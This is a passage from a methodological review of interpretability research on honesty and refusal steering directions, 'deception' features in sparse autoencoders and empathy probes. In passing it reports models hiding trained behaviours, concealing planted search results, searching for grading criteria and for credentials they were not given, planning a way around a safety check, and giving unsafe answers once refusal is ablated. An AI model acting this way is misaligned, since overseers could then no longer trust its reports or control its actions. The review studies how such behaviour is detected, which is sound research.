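| Move to a target | 81.2% | 95% | about 9% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5% | 80% | about 42% |

The method that scored highest for honesty also made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Herbster and colleagues explain that many harmless tokens fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method changed them too. This makes the 95 per cent in *Among Us* hard to interpret, since the impostors may have lost because they were honest or because they played badly. Reflection gives a smaller but more convincing gain in honesty.

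Their best evidence comes from AuditBench, in which an investigating AI tries to discover a behaviour that another model has learned to hide. The investigator succeeded 83 to 91 per cent of the time with the new honesty direction, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering and 35 to 39 per cent with an older honesty direction. It had to identify the hidden behaviour, so incoherent text or a false confession would not have been enough. These models had also learned during training to hide a behaviour, whereas on MASK the prompt tells the model to lie.

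### What a steering claim has to rule out

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can disrupt it, and it may then lie less only because it no longer follows an instruction to lie. Researchers can check for this by steering with random directions of the same size. Galeone and colleagues ran this check when they stopped Gemma from wrapping its output in code formatting. Their chosen direction worked on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

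The number of random directions used for comparison limits how small the p-value can be. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used 12 in part of a study of empathy steering and points out that the p-value could then be no lower than 1/13, or 0.077, even if the real direction outperformed them all. With 100 random directions, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Testing random directions can't show that the content of the training examples mattered. Researchers can check this by repeating the whole procedure with wrong labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a blog post about training rather than steering, describes training that changed how a model answered questions about Chinese censorship. The change was the same whether the labels were true or false. Without the false labels, researchers could easily have attributed the change to the examples being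 true.

A check on general ability and coherence rules out the possibility that the model lies less because it has become worse at everything. Coherence alone is not enough to rule this out. All three of Herbster and colleagues' methods scored about 87 to 89 out of 100 for coherence in the honesty scenarios, but when two of them were used on ordinary requests, the judge rarely preferred the answers. In long conversations, which can reveal further damage, the uniform push made the model repeat itself more.

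Researchers also need to measure behaviours that honesty steering should leave alone, in case the direction represents something broader than honesty or different from it. In all 50 of Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios the assistant has made a mistake, so an honest reply is always an admission. The direction might therefore partly represent a readiness to confess. Researchers could test this by asking a steered model about a mistake it did not make, which an honest model should deny. The results on MASK and AuditBench suggest that the direction represents more than a readiness to confess, but neither benchmark directly measures false confessions.

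Steering can also have dangerous side effects. Herbster and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking steering made models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules, so a company that steered its chatbot towards honesty might make it less safe in other ways.

### The refusal direction

The causal evidence is stronger for refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. When they added the result, models refused harmless requests. They also removed the direction at every layer and token:

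h′ = h − (r · h)r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and r · h is the model's position along it. The formula sets that position to zero and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. The models normally refused almost all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers.

Honesty steering often lacks this second test. Zou and colleagues subtracted their honesty direction, but subtracting it pushes a model towards dishonesty and doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that direction to be honest. Refusal is also much easier to measure than honesty, since anyone can see from a reply whether the model refused. To recognise a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes.

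Later work has complicated the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, though the original direction is still a powerful control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing them showed that refusal has several components. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues had already found families of directions that control refusal.

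*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for refusing a request and for representing it as harmful. Some tricks that stop a model from refusing leave its internal representation of the harm intact. An equally strong test of honesty would have to separate what a model represents as true from what it outputs. Removing a real honesty direction should make the model less likely to admit a mistake when told to be truthful, while leaving its internal representation of the mistake intact.

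## Features labelled "deception" and the problem of naming them

Researchers choose the word "honesty" before they build a lie probe or an honesty direction, but they name a sparse autoencoder's features only after training it. This removes one source of bias, since nobody has to decide in advance what the model represents, but researchers can still easily misname the features.

### How researchers train an autoencoder and name its features

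Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The autoencoder first turns a list of activations, x, into a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each feature i has its own weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ. If the sum is negative, the strength is zero and the feature is inactive. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

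x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and every direction has length 1. Two features, one along each axis, can rebuild this point with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of only 5λ. If activations like these are common in the training texts, the autoencoder's loss is lower when they have a feature of their own.

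The formula contains no measure of meaning. Templeton and colleagues concede that it is only a proxy for their goal of finding features people can understand, and that they have no way of knowing whether they have found the right ones. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token and about 65 per cent were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The activations rebuilt from the features captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones, so the features may miss up to about a third of what the model was computing at that layer.

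The names come from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20. For a few simple features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they also had another model rate how well the name fitted texts with both strong and weak activations. They then activated features artificially to see whether the output changed as the names suggested. Neither check measures how often a feature stays inactive when the concept is present, so a "deception" feature could pass both and still miss most deception.

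### Anthropic's deception features

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude that they named for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns" and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They based these names on texts that are mostly about people. The texts for treacherous turns include complaints about companies that win users over and then fill the site with advertisements, and those for biding time include lines about waiting years for revenge.

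Some of these features could change what the model did. When the researchers fixed the secrecy feature at five times its normal maximum, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

The researchers also tried to correct a falsehood. Asked to "forget" a word, Claude normally claims to have done so, although it can't delete anything from the conversation. Just before the reply, a feature they had named for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they fixed that feature at twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. A different feature, named for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Since two features with quite different names had much the same effect, the effect doesn't establish that either name is right.

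Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of deception features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on countless stories of betrayal will presumably represent betrayal somehow. They suggested that it is more useful to ask when the features become active.

### Deception features in system cards

Anthropic has since used features to look for problems in new models before release. It reports the results in system cards, which developers publish to describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the first to draw on mechanistic interpretability. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when testers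 tried to trick the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases behaved worse.

In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, Anthropic used features to investigate one odd conversation. An AI auditor had planted false search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team in the middle of a scandal. An early version of the model did not mention them and gave the user a cheerful summary of interpretability research from memory. Before the reply, a feature for ignoring prompt injections (material planted to manipulate a model) was active, as was one that Anthropic named "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the results as planted and had represented its silence about them as a kind of concealment.

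Anthropic found some separate support for this by having the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as an analyst commenting on the conversation. The model often identified the search results as fake, and in 12 of 30 such analyses it wrote that the reply could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive. But a model can identify these things as a commentator without having represented them while writing the reply.

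Anthropic called a second feature in the same card "fraud/deception" because it was active on descriptions of scams. The feature also became active when the model played a human character, even in a harmless exercise for training call centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning and suggested that the model might be checking whether the role-play was deceptive. It could not rule out that the model regarded the role-play as deception.

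Another, more mundane explanation is that the feature responds to assumed identities. Many of the scam texts involved somebody assuming a false identity, and the feature made the model more likely to write "fake", "false" and "disguise". If Anthropic had named it "assumed identity", its activity during role-play would not have been surprising. The lie probes that Gupta and colleagues tested similarly raised false alarms when a model rehearsed a play.

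By April 2026, Anthropic was using features on a much larger scale, to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature for deception, unsafe behaviour or another listed concept reached the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic discarded groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and staff read the most worrying of the rest.

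A feature used this way doesn't need a perfect name, because somebody checks what the model did. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria used to grade its work and found them. That search would be worth knowing about whatever the feature was called. In another transcript, a feature for guilt was active when the model emptied some files instead of deleting them. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug, and emptying the files was a valid solution. But reading flagged transcripts can't reveal what the features missed, so the method is much better at finding problems than at showing there are none.

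### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In the system cards, the names mostly help staff decide what to read. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, based a much larger conclusion on such names. They first told models from three companies to focus on the act of focusing and to keep feeding their output back into the process, then asked what, if anything, the models were experiencing. Six of the seven models described an experience in at least 96 per cent of trials, and the seventh did so in 66 per cent. After other prompts, such as one about Roman history, nearly all of them denied having experiences, though Claude 4 Opus often reported experiences anyway.

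To test whether the models were playing a part, Berg and colleagues used features of Llama 3.3 70B that a company called Goodfire had made available. They chose ones with names such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they gave the model the focusing prompt, suppressed or amplified two to four of these features at random, and asked whether it was conscious, telling it to answer honestly. The model said yes in 96 per cent of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16 per cent with them amplified.

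Amplifying the role-play and deception features produced fewer claims of experience. Berg and colleagues argue that it should have produced more if those claims were role-play. They write that, taken at face value, this implies that the models may be role-playing when they deny experience. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

They offer further evidence that the features concern honesty in general. On the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified. The news site The Decoder accepted the names and described the features as adjusting the model's tendency to role-play or deceive.

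The difference between 96 and 16 per cent is too large to be luck. But a feature's name may not predict what happens when someone changes it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that strongly amplifying a feature associated with a forbidden action often prevented the action. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that such features carry disapproval as well as content, so that slight amplification brings the idea to mind and strong amplification triggers a refusal.

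*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a small model, Qwen 3 4B. It identified 112 deception features using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. Suppressing the ten most common features turned every deceptive reply into a non-deceptive one. Amplifying them made 21 per cent of the non-deceptive replies deceptive, as their labels would suggest, but also made half of the deceptive replies non-deceptive.

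If the features in Llama work like this, amplifying "deception" could make the model avoid false statements more strongly, and suppressing it would weaken that tendency. A model trained to deny being conscious would then deny it more firmly when the features were amplified. This would account for the same results as Berg and colleagues' explanation without implying anything about whether the model is conscious.

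Amplifying the features may also have changed what the model wrote about. Some of the published denials are about pretence, as when the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". Pushing the model towards text about illusions and cover stories could easily produce a sentence like that, which happens to be a denial.

Berg and colleagues considered another explanation, that suppressing the features merely weakens the model's training to deny consciousness. They point out that suppression produced no claims of experience after the other prompts, which is a good control and shows that the focusing prompt matters. They also found that suppression did not make the model produce violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm content, as it might have if it weakened safety training in general. But the scores for such content were near the bottom of the scale, and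 a trained refusal to write violent text may be harder to remove than a trained denial of consciousness. The toxicity score also rose from 1.00 with the features suppressed to 2.05 with them amplified, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the features affected more than honesty.

Berg and colleagues also give no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If it would have scored 44 per cent or more, suppression did not make it more truthful, and the difference between the suppressed and amplified scores shows only that amplification made it less truthful.

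They don't report a comparison with random features either. Anthropic found that suppressing features related to being tested made Opus 4.5 behave slightly worse in simulated audits, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. Another useful control would be to suppress the deception features and ask the model whether it has a body or had lunch today. If it falsely said yes to those questions too, that would suggest that suppressing the features doesn't simply make the model more honest.

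Berg and colleagues also concede that models might imitate the way people write about their inner lives without representing this as role-play. Suppressing a role-play feature would then not remove the imitation, even if the feature were named correctly.

### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists face the same kind of problem in brain imaging when they infer a mental state from an active brain region. This is called reverse inference, and Poldrack set out the problem with it in 2006. Frightening pictures may make the amygdala more active, but the amygdala is also active in many other states, so inferring fear from its activity is unreliable. The oxytocin researchers who took a changed amygdala response as a sign that the spray had reached the brain were reasoning in much the same way.

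How far an active region, or an active feature, supports a conclusion depends on what else activates it:

P(deception | active) = P(active | deception) × P(deception) / P(active)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are deceptive, 100 are harmless role-play and 850 are neither. A "deception" feature is active in 90 per cent of the deceptive replies, 90 per cent of the role-play and 2 per cent of the rest. It is therefore active in 45 + 90 + 17 = 152 replies. Only 45 of these, or about 30 per cent, are deceptive, even though the feature detects most of the deceptive replies.

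Reading the top 20 texts is a poor way to discover that the feature also responds to role-play. They show what the feature responds to most strongly, and if those texts are about scams, role-play may not appear among them. For this reason, Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts that its monitoring had flagged.

A better way is to run the feature on millions of texts and count how often it is active without deception. Researchers can also write honest texts full of words like "secret" and "disguise", and deceptive texts without them, to see whether the feature responds to the words or to the deception. A reverse inference from a feature that had passed such tests could be quite strong, but it is weak when researchers have only a name and a few examples.

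### What the dead salmon showed

In a well-known warning about brain imaging, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish where the signal seemed to follow the task.

A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and researchers test each one for activity. If there are 50,000 cubes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 50 will appear active by chance. Researchers correct for multiple tests by requiring stronger evidence for each cube. When Bennett and colleagues applied such corrections, no active areas remained.

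Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, complain that people keep citing the salmon as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. The salmon paper's only point, made repeatedly, was that researchers should correct for multiple tests. But its only picture showed the uncorrected results, and readers remember pictures. The original data are lost, so Taylor and colleagues scanned a second dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard. As in the original study, they found active areas before correction and none afterwards.

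The same arithmetic applies when researchers search an autoencoder for features that differ between honest and deceptive replies. Testing a million features at the 0.05 level should produce about 50,000 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.00000005. The blog post *When are concealment features learned* describes a search that used this correction. The search compared 3,573 pairs of replies in which a model either concealed or confessed a trained habit, and found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment.

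Chance is not a plausible explanation for those 43 features, but the correction does not show what they represent. The post describes one as "appreciative / validating deflection" and another as boilerplate self-description. These could represent how evasive replies tend to sound, so an honest reply in the same style might activate them too.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. To demonstrate the easy version, the paper replaces everything that BERT, an older language model, has learned with random numbers, then runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe trained on them predicts this better than chance.

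A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't explain the probe's result. A random network can't understand a film review, but it turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations for "terrible" usually come from bad reviews. The activations do contain information about the review, but it comes from the text and the probe's training labels, not from anything the model has learned.

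Autoencoders have the same weakness. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights. Researchers usually name a feature after the theme of the texts that activate it, but this finding means that an obvious theme is not enough to show that the model learned the concept. An untrained model could well contain a feature that responds to the word "lie", but it is harder to see how it could contain one that responds to secrecy in several languages, or that makes the model plan a lie when artificially activated.

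The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the model and reporting only results that exceed that baseline. For probes, this removed some false findings and considerably shrank the remaining effects. Researchers can also randomise only part of the model, or use a copy saved early in training, to find where a result comes from.

A randomised copy doesn't address the paper's larger concern, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained model equally well, because large networks often have more than one internal route to the same output. If so, finding a feature that changes a behaviour doesn't show that the model normally uses that feature. Claude's failure to forget a word may be an example, since a "conflict" feature and an "honesty" feature both corrected it.

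### Are features better than simple probes?

Autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so they should offer something that a simple probe does not. The evidence on detection is discouraging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 tests by Kantamneni and colleagues in which autoencoders often failed to generalise. Moustafa and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary activations for detecting lies.

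In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino compared single features with a logistic regression probe on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, testing whether each could distinguish people and things the model had information about from those it did not. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814 (95 per cent interval 0.731 to 0.898), and the probe had an AUROC of 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino calls them statistically indistinguishable, but the probe may well be better. The single feature still did respectably, given that the probe could use every activation at its layer.

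Templeton and colleagues had already defended autoencoders on other grounds. One training run yields millions of features, and finding a relevant one then takes only a prompt or two, whereas every new probe needs its own set of examples. They also built simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find their features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They acknowledged that the test used very few examples, which puts a probe at a disadvantage.

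Their better argument is that features can reveal something nobody thought to look for. They had not expected an "internal conflict" feature to matter when Claude claimed to forget a word. They also mention a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but the model represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. With an autoencoder, researchers do not have to assume that the model tracks colour. This could matter more than a few points of AUROC when they are looking for a hidden goal that developers have not imagined.

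Anthropic has since tried to replace short names with fuller descriptions. For Mythos Preview, it trained an earlier version of the model to turn activations into sentences, then compared those sentences with the features. In one case, the model planned a way around a safety check while features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the sentences described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around the check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

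The sentences need checking too. Anthropic warns that they can include invented details. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes a method of this kind, raises the problem of how to tell whether an explanation is good when nobody knows what an activation encodes. The same problem applies to features.

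## Empathy directions in language models

People have used mirror neurons, like oxytocin, to explain empathy. These cells may contribute something to empathy, but nobody has shown that they are its basis. Researchers described them in 1992 in macaque monkeys, where they fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Many people took them for the basis of empathy, and The Psychologist recalls commentators who credited them with our willingness to help strangers. Bekkali, Youssef and colleagues, in *Is the Putative Mirror Neuron System Associated with Empathy?*, found only "preliminary evidence" of a link. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes that the brain areas involved help to distinguish observed actions, such as different grips, but not to infer what the other person intends. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science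 of Mirror Neurons* (2024), the cells have since dropped out of scientific discussion, though *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022) still argues for a broader "mirror mechanism" with a role in social interaction.

### An empathy probe tested on 15 pairs

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as the willingness to set a task aside to help someone in need. In one scenario, a model is supposed to collect coins efficiently but sees somebody harassing a bystander.

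Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five such scenarios. For one text in each pair, the model was told to put empathy and compassion first, even if that was less efficient, and for the other, to complete the objective and treat everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. Cadile ran the texts through three smaller models and, at each of five layers, took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, using 35 of the pairs. The other 15 pairs were used for testing.

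At the best layer, the AUROC was 1.0 for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.996 for Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training. Fifteen texts of each kind make 225 pairs, so 0.996 means that Dolphin's probe ranked one pair incorrectly.

Cadile chose the best layer using the same 15 pairs, which tends to inflate the result. This matters little for Phi-3 and Dolphin, whose worst layers still scored 0.960 and 0.969. Qwen's scores ranged from 0.791 to 1.0, so its perfect score needs checking on new pairs.

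A larger test would not settle what the probe detects, because the instructions changed much more than empathy. Cadile's comparison with 100 random directions in Phi-3 gives a sense of how different the texts were. The random directions had an average AUROC of 0.50, as expected, but a standard deviation of 0.24. If the two kinds of text had been alike, the standard deviation would have been roughly

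√((15 + 15 + 1) / (12 × 15 × 15)) ≈ 0.11.

The paper does not include this calculation. The wider spread suggests that many random directions also separated the texts, some of them the wrong way round. A probe could therefore have succeeded by using any of several differences between the texts.

Cadile did rule out the simplest explanation, that the probe relied only on empathy-related words. Removing 41 of them, such as "compassion", left the score for Phi-3 at 1.0. But the efficient texts presumably still contained words about objectives and optimisation, which a probe could also use to tell the texts apart.

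Cadile also argues that Dolphin's high score is strong evidence of "genuine empathic reasoning", since the score can't come from safety training. However, Dolphin only processed texts that other models had written. Its score shows that its activations differ between caring and businesslike texts, but doesn't show that it reasons empathically.

### A correlation from 12 texts

Cadile next compared the Phi-3 probe with human ratings of 12 texts that Phi-3 had written, scored 0, 1 or 2 for empathy. The correlation was 0.71 (p = 0.010). To find its 95 per cent interval, one first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

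z = ½ ln((1 + 0.71) / (1 − 0.71)) ≈ 0.887

The standard error on this scale depends only on the number of texts:

1 / √(12 − 3) ≈ 0.333

The interval for z is 0.887 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 0.234 to 1.541, which converts back to a correlation between about 0.23 and 0.91. The probe might therefore account for anywhere from 5 per cent to more than 80 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The interval is approximate because the ratings take only three values.

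The probe in this comparison came from layer 8. Layer 12 had the higher AUROC, but Cadile doesn't report its correlation. The abstract calls the ratings "behavioral scores", but the probe was scoring finished texts. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the probe can predict what a model will do in one of the games, and Cadile leaves testing real game outputs to future work.

Probes from the other two models did badly on the same 12 texts. Cadile reports correlations of −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin. When the task was simply to classify texts as empathic or not, the Qwen probe was right 42 per cent of the time and the Dolphin probe 58 per cent. Cadile attributes this to each model arranging its activations differently, so a direction from one means nothing in another. That would explain why a direction from Phi-3 doesn't work in Qwen, but not why a probe built for Qwen, reading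 Qwen's own activations, fails to give high scores to the texts that people found empathic. Even if each model's scores are on a different scale, its probe should still rank the more empathic texts higher.

The small sample limits this criticism too. By the same calculation, the intervals are about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen and −0.44 to 0.68 for Dolphin, so moderate agreement is still possible.

### Empathy or the absence of a task?

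All 12 texts had negative scores on the Phi-3 probe, and the more empathic ones were less negative. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. The negative scores are poor evidence for this, because zero has no special meaning on a direction made by subtracting two averages. But the suggestion is still a good one, because subtracting the efficient texts from the empathic ones gives a direction that points away from efficiency as much as towards empathy, and the calculation cannot separate the two.

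Researchers could also run the probe on a third group of texts, such as recipes or descriptions of landscapes, which involve neither a person in distress nor an objective to maximise. If these scored as high as the empathic texts, "empathy" would be the wrong name for the direction.

Cadile also steered the models along the direction and reports success rates of 65 per cent for Qwen and 62 per cent for Phi-3. For Dolphin, adding empathy succeeded 94 per cent of the time, but subtracting it produced empty replies, repeated words or fragments of code. These rates are hard to interpret because Cadile does not define success precisely or report how often steering along a random direction would have succeeded.

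In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded only 50 per cent of the time for Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile considers this a sign that models resist steering where safety is at stake. But all three models were already fairly empathic in that scenario without steering, so the direction had less room to increase their empathy.

### Decoding, scores and readers

Jisun separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether researchers can decode empathy from a model's activations, whether steering changes automated empathy scores, and whether people notice the difference.

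The study covers empathy in text, not a model's inner experience. It divides empathy into an affective part (responding warmly to someone's feelings) and a cognitive part (showing an understanding of what they are going through). The examples come from EPITOME, a set of replies to people seeking support online. Human annotators had graded each reply from 0 to 2 on each part.

For each part, Jisun used 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies to find a direction in three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Empathic replies also tend to use different words, so Jisun used a separate language program to reduce the surface content of each text to one number, then removed from the probe's score whatever that number could predict. The high- and low-scoring groups still differed on held-out examples, with average effect sizes (d) between 0.67 and 1.10. This check is stricter than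 deleting a list of words, though a single number can't capture every difference in wording. So the answer to the first question is yes, at least for empathy as these annotators graded it.

### Positive controls for an empathy score

Answering the second question requires scoring the steered replies. Jisun scored them with two language models, GPT-4o and one from the company Moonshot, and with a classifier trained on the EPITOME grades. If steering leaves a score unchanged, the method may have failed to detect a real change, so each method needs a positive control, like the oxytocin that Christensen and colleagues added to plasma.

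As a positive control, Jisun compared unsteered replies to emotional prompts with unsteered replies to neutral ones. A reply to someone whose sibling has stopped speaking to them should score higher for empathy than an answer to a factual question. The table gives the difference between the two groups as an effect size (d), based on 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts.

| Part of empathy | Scoring method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
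|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | GPT-4o | 4.16 | 4.26 | 3.65 |
| Affective | Moonshot judge | 3.19 | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| Affective | Classifier | 2.93 | 2.67 | 4.39 |
| Cognitive | GPT-4o | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Cognitive | Moonshot judge | −0.06 | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Cognitive | Classifier | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

All three methods easily pass the affective part, but their results differ on the cognitive part. When Jisun increased the number of neutral prompts to 40, the classifier's effect size for Qwen fell to zero. A study that used only GPT-4o would not have shown this problem.

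The classifier takes the prompt as input along with the reply, so it might have passed the affective test just by detecting emotional prompts. Jisun replaced the prompts with a fixed placeholder and got almost the same separation, which shows that the difference came from the replies.

### A partial gain in one model

Steering with the affective direction had its clearest effect in Qwen, where it raised the classifier's affective score by 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 2. Jisun calculated that this was about 26 per cent of the natural gap of 1.10 between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gain was 0.11 in Llama (8 per cent of its gap) and 0.05 in Gemma (4 per cent). The Llama gain appeared only at a layer chosen without the correction for wording.

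A rise in the score could mean that any push towards supportive language looks empathic to the classifier. Jisun tested this by directly comparing the two directions. In Qwen, the affective direction raised the affective score by 0.31 more than the cognitive direction did (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.43). In Llama the difference was 0.14, and in Gemma there was none. This is the kind of comparison that the 2005 trust experiment lacked. (Subtracting the separately published changes for Qwen gives 0.38 instead of 0.31, a discrepancy that does not affect the conclusion.)

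The effect is therefore specific to the affective direction in two models, but it may be an effect on emotional language. Both the direction and the classifier come from the same human grades. If annotators tended to give high grades to replies with phrases like "I'm so sorry", steering could raise the classifier's score by adding such phrases, without making the replies more considerate.

The language-model judges' scores provide only limited support. When Jisun changed the steering in Qwen from strongest negative to strongest positive, the affective score GPT-4o assigned rose by 0.66 on a 1-to-7 scale, less than the one-point change Jisun treats as practically significant. The Moonshot judge's scores did not confirm the rise.

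### Why "unmeasurable" is different from "no effect"

Adding the cognitive direction left the classifier's cognitive score roughly flat in every model. Jisun does not conclude that the steering failed. A reply about a family quarrel is easy to distinguish from an answer to a factual question, but steering would produce a much subtler difference. So Jisun built a harder positive control from 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and ending. In the middle, one described the person's particular experience and the other offered a generic acknowledgement.

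The classifier gave the more understanding reply the higher score in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.16). In a separate test, it gave none of 617 replies the middle grade, so in practice it sorts replies into high and low. A modest improvement in understanding could easily leave such a score unchanged. Jisun therefore calls the effect of adding the cognitive direction unmeasurable, because one would expect a flat score whether or not the steering worked.

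This conclusion is right, though the control is itself small. With 16 pairs, a test would detect a medium difference (d = 0.5) slightly less than half the time. The classifier may be more sensitive than the control suggests, but its null result means little until somebody shows this.

Jisun found one measurable cognitive effect. Removing the cognitive direction from Gemma lowered the classifier's cognitive score from 0.31 to 0.11, a drop about as large as the model's natural gap between emotional and neutral prompts. It also shortened the average reply from 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o gives longer replies higher scores. After Jisun adjusted for length and for differences between prompts, the drop in GPT-4o's score shrank from 0.40 points to a non-significant 0.13, while the classifier's drop hardly changed. This suggests that Gemma uses something along that direction when it expresses understanding,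 although the shorter replies may have differed in other ways too.

Some of the early estimates were also too large, as estimates from small samples often are. In Llama, the estimated gain from affective steering on GPT-4o's scale fell from 1.38 points with eight prompts to 0.62 with 50, and the interval then included zero. In Gemma, the drop on the same scale shrank from 0.53 points with 15 prompts to 0.40 with 50.

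For the third question, six volunteers compared pairs of replies without knowing which was which. They too had to pass a positive control, which used eight pairs written to differ in warmth and eight written to differ in understanding. They chose the warmer reply in 23 of 42 decisions and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, both close to guessing. When they compared steered with unsteered replies, they preferred the steered one 13 times, preferred the unsteered one 16 times and saw no difference 19 times.

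These volunteers could not reliably identify the differences that were introduced on purpose, so Jisun does not conclude that people can't tell when a model has been steered towards empathy. Trained raters or more obvious examples might produce a different result.

### Three directions that interfere with one another

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same EPITOME grades but divided empathy into three parts. Two of them, emotional reactions and interpretations, correspond to Jisun's affective and cognitive parts. The third is explorations, such as asking the person to say more. The paper found a direction for each part in Llama, Qwen and Mistral 7B.

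The three directions are different but not independent. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Emotional reactions and explorations were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between 0.08 and 0.13. Interpretations and explorations had a cosine between −0.45 and −0.53, so pushing towards one partly pushes away from the other.

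In Llama, adding the exploration direction raised the exploration score by 0.57 but also lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.225. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may replace sympathetic phrases. Whatever the reason, a developer can't increase empathy as a whole by steering along a single direction.

Ha and colleagues got large gains from steering towards interpretation, which seems to contradict Jisun's results on the cognitive part. But they scored the same replies with both an EPITOME classifier and GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores disagreed. The table gives the change in each part's score, on a scale from 0 to 2, after adding twice its direction.

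| Direction and scorer | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions, classifier | +0.065 | +0.235 | +0.155 |
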